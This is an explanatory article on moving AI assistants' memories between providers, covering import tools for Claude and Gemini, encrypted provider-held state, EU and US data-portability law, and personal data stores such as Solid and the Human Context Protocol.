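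This method relies on the old assistant to report what it has stored. When Jarin and colleagues asked ChatGPT what it remembered, its answer left out many stored details. Tech Policy Press's *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough* likewise found that ChatGPT's account of a user's personal life didn't fully match its list of saved memories. Anthropic's prompt is much more thorough than either question and may do better, but nobody has tested it in the same way. Nadia would be wise to copy her memory page as well.

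Claude may also discard some of what she imports. Anthropic says Claude's memory focuses on work and may not keep unrelated personal details, so it could leave out that she is vegetarian. This is a little odd, since another Anthropic help page says Claude remembers the people and places in a user's life. The import should also omit information about her knee unless she has opted in to sensitive topics. She can review the new entries and tell Claude what to add, but Anthropic calls the feature experimental.

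The line about her anxiety will be transferred to Claude only if ChatGPT reports it. It would then appear as a dated sentence, because the prompt's format has no place to record whether the user stated something or the system inferred it. Claude would have the conclusion without the eleven conversations that led to it, and might treat a guess as something she had said.

### Moving from ChatGPT to Gemini

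Gemini accepts both kinds of copy. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes a similar prompt for memories. Gemini puts the memories in a new chat and uses them in later ones. Gemini can also import the ZIP file from ChatGPT or Claude, up to five gigabytes at a time and five files a day. Nadia can then search her old conversations in Gemini and continue them.

With the full chats, Gemini could find patterns that no summary includes, such as her habit of giving up on the meal plan on Thursdays. It could also draw its own conclusion from the eleven conversations about her knee, which may be better or worse than ChatGPT's.

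Google saves imported chats in the user's activity and uses them to improve its services, including training AI models. Nadia may have kept her conversations out of OpenAI's training for years, but importing them would let Google train on them. She could later delete individual imported chats, but Google may already have trained a model on them.

If she lives in the UK, she may not have this choice. Google excluded the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area at launch, and its help page still listed them as excluded in April. Google also excludes work and school accounts and anyone under 18. She could still paste a note about herself into an ordinary Gemini chat, as she did with her meal plan.

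| Part of the record | How it leaves ChatGPT | What Claude's import does | What Gemini's import does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | In the ZIP file | Doesn't take chat files | Takes the ZIP file |
| Saved entries | In text that ChatGPT writes, or copied from the memory page | Splits the pasted text into new entries and may drop some | Puts the pasted text in a new chat |
| Inferences | Only if ChatGPT reports them | Stores them without the chats behind them | Stores them, and may draw others from imported chats |
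| Project files | OpenAI's export page doesn't mention them | Nothing; the user uploads them again | Nothing; the user uploads them again |
| Connected accounts | The originals stay in the mail or calendar service | Nothing; the user reconnects them | Nothing; the user reconnects them |

Reconnecting accounts after switching assistants is a nuisance, but the requirement is worth keeping. If the exported file included account permissions, anyone who obtained it might be able to open the user's mailbox.

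The Gemini tool can also roughly approximate a standing link. If Nadia uploads a newer export, Gemini adds the new conversations and overwrites the old copies. But she would have to request each export and wait for it, and nothing would transfer back to ChatGPT.

Someone leaving Claude can ask it to write out its memories word for word, or can copy them from the memory page. In Jarin and colleagues' audit, the page showed far more than Claude's answer did, so it looks like the safer source. Anthropic has changed the memory system since the audit, however.

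### What only the old provider can read

Transcripts record what the user and the assistant wrote to each other, but a model may also work with material that never appears there. Earendil, a company that develops AI tools, proposes a test for missing material in *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (July 2026). The user exports a session, cuts off the old provider and asks another provider's model to carry on. The new model doesn't have to produce the same words, but it should be able to understand what happened and take over.

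Earendil turns this into five questions:

- Can the user see what the model saw and what its tools did?
- Does the export make sense without the old provider's help?
- Can different software rebuild an equivalent input from it?
- Can a person work out afterwards why the system acted as it did?
- Can the user find and remove every copy on the provider's servers that the session depends on?

The test concerns the connections that software developers use to build products on a company's models. Earendil finds more and more "provider-sealed state" in these connections, its term for information that only the original provider can open. One example is the model's reasoning, the working it produces before an answer. OpenAI can return this reasoning in encrypted form, which the developer sends back with the next request but can't read. Anthropic does something similar and, according to Earendil,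 ties the reasoning to the model that produced it, so even another Claude model can't use it.

Another example is compacted context. When a conversation grows too long for the model's input, the provider can replace the older part with a condensed version. If the provider encrypts that version, a rival's model receives unreadable characters in place of the earlier work.

Records of web searches are also incomplete. The developer gets the answer and perhaps a list of links, but not the passages the model read or the results it rejected. Some exports contain only a reference number for material on the provider's servers. OpenAI keeps stored responses for at least 30 days by default, and one of Google's systems keeps them for 55 days on its paid tier and one day on the free one. After that, the reference number may no longer retrieve the material.

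Encrypting the reasoning can protect privacy. If the developer holds the encrypted reasoning, OpenAI can decrypt it briefly for the next request without keeping a copy between requests. Earendil accepts that this is better than storing everything on OpenAI's servers, but points out that the encryption hides the reasoning only from the user, since OpenAI can still read it.

How much this matters depends on the task. Nadia loses nothing by leaving behind the reasoning for last March's curry. But if an agent has spent three days planning her walking holiday and she switches halfway through, the new agent would get a shortlist of hotels with no record of which others the old one had rejected, or why. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* says that a plain-text handover "reconstructs rather than transfers" the model's reasoning. The new agent could repeat the research, but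 that would take time and money.

Personal data is harder to locate in an agent than in a chat history. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the software that supplies its tools, memory, files and permissions. Personal data can sit in several of these places. The Initiative called progress on portability so far "inconsistent and very incomplete".

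### Why AI also makes moving easier

The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) works with technology companies on ways to move personal data between services. Before AI, much of the work went into formats. If ten services each store photos differently, they need 90 one-way converters to move photos directly between every pair. If they agree on a common format, or schema, each needs only one converter into it and one out of it, which makes 20. But someone has to design the schema and persuade everyone to use it.

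A language model can read a list of memories written by a rival's assistant, in whatever layout the rival chose, and pick out the facts. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* suggests that the problem of a shared schema "disappears" if importers can take data in any format. Claude's import tool works roughly this way.

I think this is right about getting data in but too optimistic about keeping it intact. When a model extracts key information, its selection determines what is kept, and the user may not notice what is missing. *Memory Belongs to the User* (Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, 2026) proposes an open standard that would prevent such losses when memory moves between companies. Under the specification, *Portable Memory*, a new service must pass along unchanged any information it can't interpret. Services transfer the original text, and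 each makes its own embeddings from it because embeddings depend on the model. Deleting text must also delete everything derived from it. This depends on providers adopting the standard, and they have little reason to make it easier for users to leave.

The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) is also still working on shared formats. Its first AI partner was Inflection, the company behind an assistant called Pi. DTI's *An inflection point for personal AI portability* (2024) announced the partnership as Inflection was turning towards business customers, when it presumably had less to lose by letting consumers leave. The two organisations produced a common format for conversation histories, and DTI's *AI & Data Portability* now offers a specification covering messages, context and metadata (details such as dates).

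The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) has also broadened its view of what users should be able to take with them. Its 2024 article *Digging in on personal AI portability* included what users type, what the assistant replies and what the system observes, but excluded data the system derives from these for its own use. That would have left out the line about Nadia's anxiety. The article also noted that a company could exploit this exclusion by processing everything into a form it didn't have to hand over, then deleting the raw data. The principles DTI published in 2025 cover personal data used to customise a service, which seems to include inferences, though not the model itself.

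*Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability* (Borem and Dusseault, 2026) lists obstacles besides formats, including tools that are hard to use and a lack of trust between the companies involved. DTI vets companies through a registry before they receive data directly from another service, but it can't vet a site to which a user uploads her own ZIP file.

### Choosing what to take

An export puts years of private information into one readable file. OpenAI requires users to be signed in to download it, but once it is on a laptop, anyone who can open the laptop can read it. Tech and Social Cohesion warns that a portable profile is "also a portable dossier" and gives the more dangerous example of someone in a conflict zone stopped at a checkpoint with such a file on their phone.

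The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, built a tool called Selective Memory to reduce this risk. It reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude file on the user's own device and flags conversations that look sensitive, such as those about health, money or location. The user chooses which conversations to keep and what to black out, then saves a cleaned file for the new service. Nadia, for example, could take her recipe conversations to Gemini and leave out the ones about her knee.

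The tool finds sensitive conversations with simple keyword and pattern rules, which will probably catch "knee pain" but may miss a complaint that the stairs are getting harder. The rules also reflect CDT's idea of what is sensitive. In some countries, a person's ethnicity or attendance at a protest may be more dangerous to reveal than their bank balance. Because the code is open, others can add rules. Users have to install the programming language Python and review the conversations one by one, which few people with three years of chats will do. CDT calls the tool "a demonstration to prompt action from prominent AI companies", and those companies could build the same step into their export pages.

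Selective Memory cleans only the copy that moves to the new assistant. The original export remains on the device until the user deletes it, and the old provider still has the chats. For someone in real danger, an assistant that keeps nothing after each session may be safer than any export tool.

Nadia's file also contains information about other people, including her partner's peanut allergy and perhaps her mother's knee, and neither of them agreed to share it with a second company. Under DTI's earlier principles, portability shouldn't extend to data that harms other people's privacy. Applied strictly, this would prevent the transfer of most ordinary chats, and an assistant that planned dinners without knowing about the allergy could seriously harm her partner. It seems more reasonable to let Nadia take what she needs for her own use and to stop the new provider from building profiles of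 the people she mentions. A cleaning tool could help by flagging names as well as topics.

### Who gains from easy imports

Easy imports could also make the largest companies larger. MediaPost's *Google Lets Users 'Import Memories' Into Gemini* (2026) says the feature would substantially affect people in advertising. Google doesn't currently use Gemini chats for ads, but it can combine the imports with a user's email and search history if she connects those services. A small company would have much less data to combine with the same file.

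On the other hand, blocking imports to protect small companies would mostly protect OpenAI. In Zou's survey, far more people used ChatGPT than Gemini as their main assistant, so making it easy to switch to Gemini weakens ChatGPT's lead. Start-ups can also write software to read the same ZIP file. Without it, they would have to win over users who couldn't bring their history with them.

Under DTI's principles, transfers should be reciprocal, so a company that accepts users' data from other services should also let them export it. Nadia could then leave Google as easily as she arrived, but Google would still have everything she had brought unless she deleted it first.

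## What the law lets users take with them

Users keep their legal rights even if a provider weakens its export tool. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people two useful rights over data about them, whether or not they own it, and UK law has close equivalents. Article 15 lets Nadia obtain a copy of the personal data a company holds about her. Article 20 lets her take some of that data to another company.

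### Seeing an inference and moving it

The right of access in Article 15 covers any information that relates to Nadia, and the company normally has a month to respond. The right to portability in Article 20 covers only data that she "provided" to the company, and only if the company processes it automatically on the basis of her consent or a contract. She receives this data in a structured format that software can read. She can also ask the company to send it straight to a rival, where technically feasible.

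Google says it relies on consent for Gemini's Memory in the EU and the UK, so the right to portability should apply there. Another provider might rely on its "legitimate interests", a different ground the GDPR allows for using personal data. It would then have to show Nadia her memory but would not have to make it portable.

Both rights cover the note that she is vegetarian, because she told the assistant so herself.

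She can probably take the number and timing of her eleven questions with her, although she never gave the assistant a list of the nights when she asked about her knee. The European data protection authorities' *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2017) count data as "provided" if a company observes it when someone uses its service, such as a search history or the heartbeat recorded by a wearable device.

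The same guidelines exclude conclusions that a company draws from the data. One of their examples is an assessment of a user's health, which closely resembles the line saying that Nadia is anxious about her health. She can still ask to see that line, because the European Data Protection Board's 2023 guidelines on the right of access include inferred data. The EU's Court of Justice also held in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on a script are the candidate's personal data. So Nadia has a right to read the line about her anxiety, but probably no right to have her provider transfer it.

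This gap matters less now that assistants can import ordinary text. Nadia could request her whole profile under Article 15, find the line and paste it into Claude, or leave it out. But an access request can be slow, produces only a snapshot, and doesn't oblige the provider to send anything to a rival. The provider may also withhold some information to protect trade secrets or other people's rights, though under the GDPR's preamble it should not refuse everything on those grounds.

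A download button doesn't necessarily satisfy the right of access, because under the Board's guidelines self-service tools must not limit what a person receives. If Zaman and Hoque are right that ChatGPT's export no longer contains memory entries, a European user can write to OpenAI and ask for them.

Companies were slow to adapt to these rights. For *The right to data portability in practice* (2019), Wong and Henderson sent 230 portability requests to a wide range of companies. They received files in many formats, some of which did not comply with the GDPR, and found that companies confused portability with other rights.

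### Continuous access, but only from gatekeepers

Even a complete copy of Nadia's memory starts to go out of date as soon as she receives it. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) has a stronger rule, but it binds only "gatekeepers", the very large companies that the European Commission has designated. Article 6(9) requires them to give users, and any company a user authorises, free, continuous and real-time access to the data the user provides or generates by using a designated service.

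Bendinelli (2025), in *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?*, applies this rule to assistants. It could let people keep several assistants synchronised and choose between them on quality rather than on how much each already knew about them. This would give rival assistants the standing link they still lack. The link might not carry the line about Nadia's anxiety, though, because that line is an inference and Article 6(9) doesn't expressly mention inferences.

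No assistant appears to be subject to this duty yet. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament, the Council* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers and 23 designated services as of April, and none of the services is an AI assistant. Google, Meta and Microsoft are among the gatekeepers, but the duty applies to each designated service separately. Google must therefore let Nadia send her search history to another company continuously, but it has no clear duty to do so for Gemini's memory. This could change, because the Commission may treat some AI features as part of a service it has already designated.

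ChatGPT's status was unclear in the summer of 2026. In June, *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation* (Crofts, 2026) reported that large technology companies were giving the Commission user numbers for their assistants. On 30 July, *ChatGPT and Roblox in the EU’s sights* (Bonini, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that ChatGPT and the games platform Roblox could be designated "gatekeepers".

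That report probably confused the DMA with the Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals mainly with illegal content and risks to society. A month later, the Commission designated both services under the DSA. According to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT is now a "Very Large Online Search Engine" and has until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations. These don't include continuous portability. On 18 November, the Commission's list of DMA news still showed no designation of an AI assistant.

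A gatekeeper designation could still follow. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it "no longer looks far-fetched", since the DMA also covers search engines. The European Commission says in its *DMA Review* that it will consider whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, another of the Act's categories.

The category the Commission chooses could determine how much of her ChatGPT memory Nadia can take with her. ChatGPT's search feature has 159.1 million users in the EU, but Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that many conversations never involve a web search. If the Commission designated ChatGPT only as a search engine, OpenAI could argue that the duty didn't cover those conversations. That might exclude most of what ChatGPT has stored about Nadia's knee. Designating ChatGPT as a virtual assistant would fit her memory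 better.

The Digital Services Act may help limit how providers steer users in the meantime. From January, OpenAI will have to assess the risks of its advertising system and publish a repository of its ads. Approved researchers will be able to request data for studies of risks to society. The Act also requires the largest services to offer every recommender system in a version that doesn't use profiling, although it isn't clear how this applies to an assistant's answers.

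### What Google must open on Android

The DMA has already affected assistants indirectly, through Google's control of Android. Gemini can read what is on the screen, respond to spoken commands and act inside other apps, while rival assistants have had much less access. On 16 July 2026, the Commission ordered Google to give rivals equal access to 11 Android features, free of charge and with the user's consent.

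The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* groups these features by purpose. Some let the user call up an assistant, for example with a wake word. Others let the assistant gather context from apps, sensors and the screen, carry out tasks in apps, or use the phone's processing power and built-in AI models. Google must comply by August 2027, but has an extra year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

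If Nadia lived in the EU, she could let a rival assistant read her calendar and shopping list on her phone, as long as those apps made the data available. The rival could then learn some of her habits without waiting for her to mention them. But the 11 features don't include Gemini's memory of her, so Google doesn't have to hand over what Gemini has inferred about her. The app data may still be enough for tasks where a little history provides most of the benefit.

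### Two American definitions of contextual data

In 2026, lawmakers in California and Kentucky proposed rules specifically for AI memory. Both bills would have required companies to hand over a user's "contextual data" within five business days. They also called for an interface that would let one AI system continuously share that data with another, if the user consented.

The two bills define contextual data differently. California's AB 2169 (CalMatters, *AB 2169*, 2026) includes prompts, conversation histories, files and preferences, and "any model-generated or inferred data" linked to them. The line about Nadia's anxiety would clearly count. Kentucky's HB 559 (Kentucky General Assembly, *An Act relating to data privacy, portability, and interoperability*, 2026) has a similar list but doesn't mention inferences.

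Nadia could still argue that Kentucky's definition includes the line, because it covers "any context associated with the user's interactions". The bill also expressly lets social media companies withhold inferences but gives AI companies no such exemption, which suggests that its drafters didn't intend one. A provider could reply that a conclusion is not context. Another drafting problem might exclude some people altogether, since the bill defines a "user" as someone who uses a social media service.

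The table compares how the European rules and the two bills would treat three entries in Nadia's profile.

| Rule | "Vegetarian" (declared) | Timing of knee questions (observed) | "Anxious about her health" (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GDPR, portability | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| DMA, if it applied to her assistant | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| California's AB 2169 | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a trade secret |
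| Kentucky's HB 559 | Yes | Yes, as metadata | Unclear |

Both bills exclude the provider's trade secrets. This is reasonable if it protects a company's method for drawing conclusions about people. But in US law a trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A provider could try to claim that a hidden profile of Nadia fits this definition. It would have a much weaker claim to an entry it had already shown her on a memory page. The exclusion could therefore give companies a reason to show users less.

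In 2022, California's attorney general concluded that the California Consumer Privacy Act lets people see the inferences a business has made about them, although the business need not reveal trade secrets. AB 2169 would also have let them move those inferences to another assistant. Kentucky's bill was stronger on deletion because it required AI companies to delete contextual data on request, while the deletion clause in California's amended bill covered only social media companies.

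AB 2169 did not become law. It passed the Assembly's privacy committee by eight votes to two in April, and lawmakers later weakened it to require the interface only where "technically feasible". The appropriations committee held the bill on 14 May, and it lapsed when the legislature's two-year session ended in November. Kentucky's definition comes from the bill as introduced in February 2026, and whether that bill became law is unconfirmed.

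A similar law in Utah, the Digital Choice Act, gives people a way to take their social media data to another platform. Oxford (2026), in *California Looks at Utah Approach to Online Data*, reports that the governor signed it in 2025 and that it was the model for California's bill. Kentucky and California tried to extend the idea to what people tell an AI model.

### Whether earlier rights changed behaviour

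Phone numbers are the most encouraging precedent. In 2003, mobile customers in the United States gained the right to keep their numbers when they changed operator. In *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (2011), Park found that prices then fell by about 7% on plans with the most minutes and 5% on medium-sized plans, but only 1% on the smallest. Customers who never switched could benefit too, because operators had to compete harder to keep them.

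The speed of the transfer seems to matter. Lyons compared countries in *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability* (2006) and found that the right to keep a phone number when changing provider increased switching and reduced prices where the transfer took five days or less, but not where it took longer. OpenAI says a data export can take up to seven days, and the GDPR gives companies a month to respond to a request.

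Getting bank customers to switch has been harder. In 2013, British banks introduced a service that transfers a customer's payments to a new account within seven working days. In 2016, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that only about 3% of personal customers changed banks each year. Many of those who stayed may have been satisfied or seen little difference between banks.

Open banking, which doesn't require customers to leave their bank, has been more popular. By mid-2025 it had more than 15 million users in the UK, according to Open Banking Limited, the organisation that sets its standards. Some use it only to make payments, so the figure doesn't measure demand for portability. But it suggests people may prefer to connect a second service rather than replace the first.

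For social media and search, the Commission's review found that about 40 outside developers had connected to the gatekeepers' portability tools. Users can now move their Facebook posts, Google searches and Amazon purchase history. However, the Commission reports that only thousands of people use these tools to download their data, out of about 450 million people in the EU. It doesn't report how many of them then left a platform.

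Far more people make a choice about their data when a service asks them directly. The DMA also requires gatekeepers to get consent before combining a person's data across services. For some gatekeepers, more than 45% of users refuse, and in some cases up to 90% do. Refusing takes one tap on a screen that the company has to show, whereas moving data means finding the tool and having somewhere to send the data. If lawmakers want people to move their AI memories, they may need to regulate how companies present the option, as well as requiring companies to offer it.

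The comparison with phone numbers may also overstate what transferring an AI memory would achieve. A transferred number works immediately with any operator, and the old operator can no longer use it for that customer, but neither is guaranteed for an AI memory.

### The security objection

A right to move data can help thieves as well as users. In *GDPArrrrr* (2019), the security researchers Pavur and Knerr tested this by sending access requests to about 150 companies in Knerr's name, with her agreement. Around a quarter of the companies that held data about her supplied it without properly checking who was asking. An impostor who obtained Nadia's AI memory would learn about her health, her family and perhaps her finances all at once. With a standing link, the impostor would also receive each new entry.

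Access to a phone's operating system carries greater risks. In *The DMA Compliance Trap*, a briefing for a network of free-market think tanks, Năsulea and Năsulea (2026) argue that the permissions letting an assistant manage a calendar could also expose private messages or let an attacker make payments. They say developers have already used the DMA to ask for message histories and Wi-Fi records. They also see a conflict with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which expects products to give outsiders no more access than necessary.

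One proposal is tiered access, in which any developer could have basic access to Android but would need security certification and the user's informed consent for deeper access. The Commission's final decision, issued three months later, moved partway towards this. Google may limit five sensitive features, including control of other apps and access to their stored data, to assistants that meet privacy and security standards. It must assess each request for access within four weeks.

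This creates a new problem, because Google now helps decide which of its competitors are safe. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) notes that the five features are among the most valuable to a rival assistant. Independent bodies can certify assistants, but Google approves those bodies, and it can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has evidence that the assistant is harming users. Some standards are also vague, such as the requirement to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". A regulator would struggle to tell whether Google had rejected a rival for good reason.

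Each additional assistant gives attackers another target, but Gemini already has deep access to the phone, so users face some of these risks whether or not rivals gain the same access. The objection is therefore a better argument for independent checks than for leaving all the access with Gemini. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, judged the Commission's draft measures "substantive and well-targeted".

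The case against moving a memory is weaker because a list of facts about Nadia can't operate her phone. A provider can reduce the danger by confirming her identity, telling her about every transfer and letting her choose which entries to send. The California and Kentucky bills required consent and reasonable security for shared data, but they didn't require companies to let her leave out individual AI memories. A transfer meant to help with dinner could therefore have included everything stored about her knee.

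## Personal data stores: keeping memory outside the assistant

When Nadia exports her assistant's memory to a rival assistant, one more company has a copy of it. She could instead keep the record in a place she controls and let each assistant request the entries it needs. This personal data store could be a folder on her laptop, a server she rents or an account with a company that hosts such data. To change assistants, she would give the new one access and remove access from the old one. If she corrected an entry, every connected assistant would get the correction the next time it searched the store.

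Developers have been building personal data stores for more than twenty years, but few people have used them. Language models remove some of the obstacles, but a company can still keep a copy of whatever its assistant reads.

### The Human Context Protocol

Shah, South and colleagues (2025), in *Robust AI Personalization Controls*, proposed a standard way for different AI systems to read and update one person's preferences, which they call the Human Context Protocol (HCP). The workshop report from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes a store built around this idea, with five parts:

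- The memory store holds entries in ordinary language. Each entry has a date, a source, a category and a level of confidence.
- The permission service checks who is making a request and which categories the user has opened to them. Permission can be temporary or lasting, and the user can withdraw it.
- The router picks out the permitted entries that matter for the task and removes unrelated details.
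- The audit log records every time an assistant reads or changes an entry, and nobody can rewrite past records.
- The interface is the set of commands available to assistants, which can add, search, update and delete entries.

The design keeps what the user has declared separate from what a model has inferred. The line saying that Nadia is anxious about her health would therefore be labelled as an inference. Anthropic's import prompt has no place for such a label.

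Shah and colleagues have a working prototype, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Human Context Protocol* describes a reference implementation, a full version for other developers to copy, as still a goal.

### One request for dietary needs

Suppose Nadia is booking a walking holiday for herself and her partner through a travel assistant she has never used. She gives it access to the diet and travel categories of her personal data store for two weeks.

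1. The assistant asks for any dietary needs that affect hotel meals. It sends a token with the request, which is a code showing that Nadia has authorised it.
2. The permission service checks the token and finds that it covers diet and travel but not health.
3. The router searches those two categories. It finds that Nadia is vegetarian, that her partner can't eat peanuts and that neither of them likes aubergine. It sends the entries about meat and peanuts and leaves out the aubergine, which won't affect the choice of hotel.
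4. The assistant looks for hotels that can cater for both of them.
5. The log records the time, the assistant's name and the two entries it received.

The assistant receives nothing about Nadia's knee or her anxiety. Ideally, it wouldn't even learn that the store contains health entries. If it searched for health problems, an empty result would reveal less than a message refusing access.

All this depends on how the store files each entry. A peanut allergy is both a dietary need and a medical condition. If the store filed it only under health, the hotel might serve Nadia's partner a meal containing peanuts. Withholding Nadia's knee problem could also lead the assistant to book a route with long descents. She could add "prefers gentle paths" under travel, so that the assistant can choose a suitable route without being given the reason, though a company could still guess it.

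### Why earlier stores found few users

Higgins, an open-source project that began in 2003, gave people a tool for managing the personal details they shared with websites, and its developers later started work on a data store. IBM and Novell joined in 2006, but the project is now inactive. Locker, funded by the start-up Singly, collected a person's purchases, browsing and other online activity so that outside developers could build apps that used this data. Singly had turned to a different product by the end of 2012 and was sold in 2013. In 2012, Narayanan, Barocas and colleagues were already trying to explain, in *A Critical Look at Decentralized Personal Data Architectures*, why such designs "have seen little adoption".

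In *openPDS*, de Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues (2014) tried to limit what data leaves the store. In their design, a music service installs a small program inside the store, which reads the listener's data there and sends back only the name of the next song. They used openPDS in two field studies, one on mental health and one with 70 young parents in and around Trento, Italy. They described the main commercial obstacle as a chicken-and-egg problem, since users wait for compatible services while services wait for users.

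The best-known project is Solid, led by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web. Each person keeps data in a "pod", and different apps can read from and write to the same pod. Berners-Lee's company Inrupt sells the software to organisations. The BBC tested pods that combined selected users' BBC viewing and listening history with their history from services such as Spotify.

The largest plan was in Flanders, where every citizen was to have a pod. Athumi runs the platform, which opened in May 2023. When Athumi and Inrupt renewed their partnership in March 2024, Inrupt (2024) said the aim was to meet demand from businesses, which use the pods to get customers' consent to see their data. Figures for how many citizens actively use their pods are hard to find.

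Solid's backers took questions about its slow adoption in a July webinar, the EDM Association's *One copy of the truth* (2026). One person had signed up for a pod in 2018 and lost access when the host suddenly shut down in 2020. The panel replied that all free hosts at the time were experiments for developers, and that most hosted pods still are.

The Stanford workshop report attributes the low uptake of personal data stores to the difficulty of running one's own store, the shortage of compatible apps and the constant work of putting data in. *Confused by SOLID* (2024) adds a privacy problem. Solid's permissions apply to whole files, and each app decides what goes into its files, so users may share more than they realise. Schneier on Security's *How the Solid Protocol Restores Digital Agency* (2025) puts more of the blame on platform companies, which profited from controlling users' data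 and resisted open standards. Schneier works for Inrupt, which sells Solid software, but the explanation is plausible, and platform companies still have that incentive.

### What language models change

Language models can read entries in any layout, so a store can be useful with a single assistant before anyone has written other apps for it. This eases the problem of users waiting for apps while developers wait for users. Conversations also produce new entries, which removes much of the work of filling the store.

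Inrupt is building an assistant, Charlie, that works this way. According to Inrupt's *Meet Charlie*, the assistant picks out the relevant data for each task, recommends an AI model and disguises personal details before the model receives them. In June 2026 the company was still working with selected organisations and had not released Charlie to the public.

People with some technical skill can already build a simple store. The Next Web's *LLMs remember your code, not your life* describes one made of plain-text notes in a private online folder, which its owner connects to several assistants through the Model Context Protocol.

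This protocol involves three pieces of software, as *Help or Hurdle?* (2025) explains. The host is the app the user talks to, such as Claude's desktop app. The server gives access to something outside the app, here the store. The client runs inside the host and passes messages between the host and the server. If Nadia asks for a recipe, the model can call the server's search tool with the word "diet". The client sends the request, the server returns the matching notes, and the app adds them to the model's input. After that, the process is the same as when the provider keeps the memory. Anthropic introduced the protocol in late 2024, and OpenAI and Google now support it too, according to *Learning Context* (2025).

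The protocol has no built-in memory function. *memorywire* (2026) estimates that a developer could add tools for remembering, recalling and forgetting in fifteen minutes, but rules about who may use them would need a separate system. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) notes that the protocol also doesn't define what a stored memory means, so two assistants could interpret the same note differently. HCP is meant to fill some of these gaps, particularly permissions.

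### How much detail an assistant needs

A store protects users better if assistants can do their work with less information. Maeda, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *Puda*, tested this with a store that records which web pages a person visits. It can share the record at three levels of detail:

- the browsing history, with addresses, titles and summaries of pages
- keywords taken from the pages, which might still include a place or an illness
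- categories chosen from a fixed list, so that nothing outside the list can leak

Eight participants in Japan browsed the web as 20 invented people, visiting 50 to 110 pages as each one. A travel planner then suggested destinations using different amounts of this information. An AI model scored each plan out of five for how well it matched the person's preferences, how novel it was and how well it justified its suggestions.

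| What the planner received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.28 |
| Account details only | 3.30 |
| Account details and categories from a list of 26 | 3.73 |
| Account details and categories from a list of 256 | 3.96 |
| Account details and categories from a list of 810 | 4.20 |
| Account details and keywords (best version) | 4.27 |
| Account details and full browsing history | 4.32 |

Maeda and colleagues report that the longest category list achieved 97.2% of the full history's score. This figure understates the loss, because the planner scored 3.30 with account details alone. The full history added 1.02 points to that and the categories added 0.90, so the categories kept about 88% of the benefit, which is still a good result for so much less information.

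The scores are only a rough guide. Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote the plans and judged them, and its scores correlated only moderately with people's, at around 0.5. Broad categories also suit the task of choosing a destination, whereas a hotel that has to avoid serving a guest peanuts would need more detail than a category such as "food".

The test was less private than the design. The planner received account details, including a name, address and date of birth, in every condition except the one with no data. The researchers chose the categories by sending browsing summaries to an OpenAI model in the cloud, as a stand-in for future models that could do this on hardware the user controls. They also designed a permission system but didn't build it.

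### Bringing the app to the data

Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025), in *Data Portability Revisited*, want to go further than pods. They object that companies use pods mainly to manage their customers' data, and that one person could end up with several pods from different organisations, each containing another copy of their data. They also say that data in a pod is accessible by default. That last objection seems too harsh on Solid itself, which lets people share specific data for specific purposes. The worry about copies is stronger. The panel at the EDM Association's webinar reassured businesses that adopting Solid doesn't mean giving up their data, so a customer's pod may only add to what a company already holds.

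In the "user-held" model that Fenwick and colleagues prefer, each person has a private space that gathers their data from phones, shops, wearable devices and online services. Apps run inside this space. For example, an app could compare someone's heart rate with the films they watch on Netflix without its developer receiving either record. An outside company that needed some of the data would have to ask first and explain why. Nadia would no longer have to carry her record from one company to the next, because the companies' software would run in her space.

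This model resembles openPDS, but with AI apps in place of small programs that each answer one question. Fenwick and colleagues argue from principle and market trends, and don't test the model. One of them, Paulius Jurcys, co-founded Prifina, which is building it.

But the leading assistants run on their providers' servers, so Nadia's notes would leave her private space as soon as an app sent them to one.

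### After an assistant has read an entry

When Nadia gets home from her holiday, she withdraws the travel assistant's access. Her store stops sending it data, but the company behind it may have kept the entries it already received. The Model Context Protocol doesn't prevent this, because it leaves the host app to manage retrieved information, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Solid doesn't prevent it either. When asked what stops a company from downloading and keeping shared data, the webinar panel answered that there is "no technical prevention of copying".

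A main assistant that Nadia uses every day could copy far more. Suppose her store has 500 entries and each request releases nine of them. If those nine were chosen at random each time, the provider would have seen about 84% of the store after 100 requests. Real requests would overlap, since planning dinner uses the same facts each time, so it would take longer, but the provider could still build a profile from these small releases.

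The provider also gets data from the conversation, which the store can't restrict. Even if Nadia's store never releases a health entry, the provider has the eleven questions she typed about her knee. To avoid having a second profile with the provider, she would need to turn off the assistant's own memory and trust the provider to respect the setting.

Contracts can deter a company that fears being caught breaking them. The Solid panel suggested using a standard, machine-readable language to attach terms to shared data, such as a ban on passing it to third parties or a six-month limit on keeping it. A company that broke the terms would face a legal claim. But Nadia would first have to find out about the breach, and a large provider might refuse her terms and offer only its own.

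An audit log shows what left the store, when, and which assistant received it. Nadia could use it to support a complaint or to work out what to ask a company to delete. It can't show what the company did with the data afterwards. The Stanford report says that trust should depend on enforceable, auditable operations rather than on companies voluntarily complying, but its log covers only operations on the store. Checking what happens to the data after that would require an auditor with access to the provider's systems.

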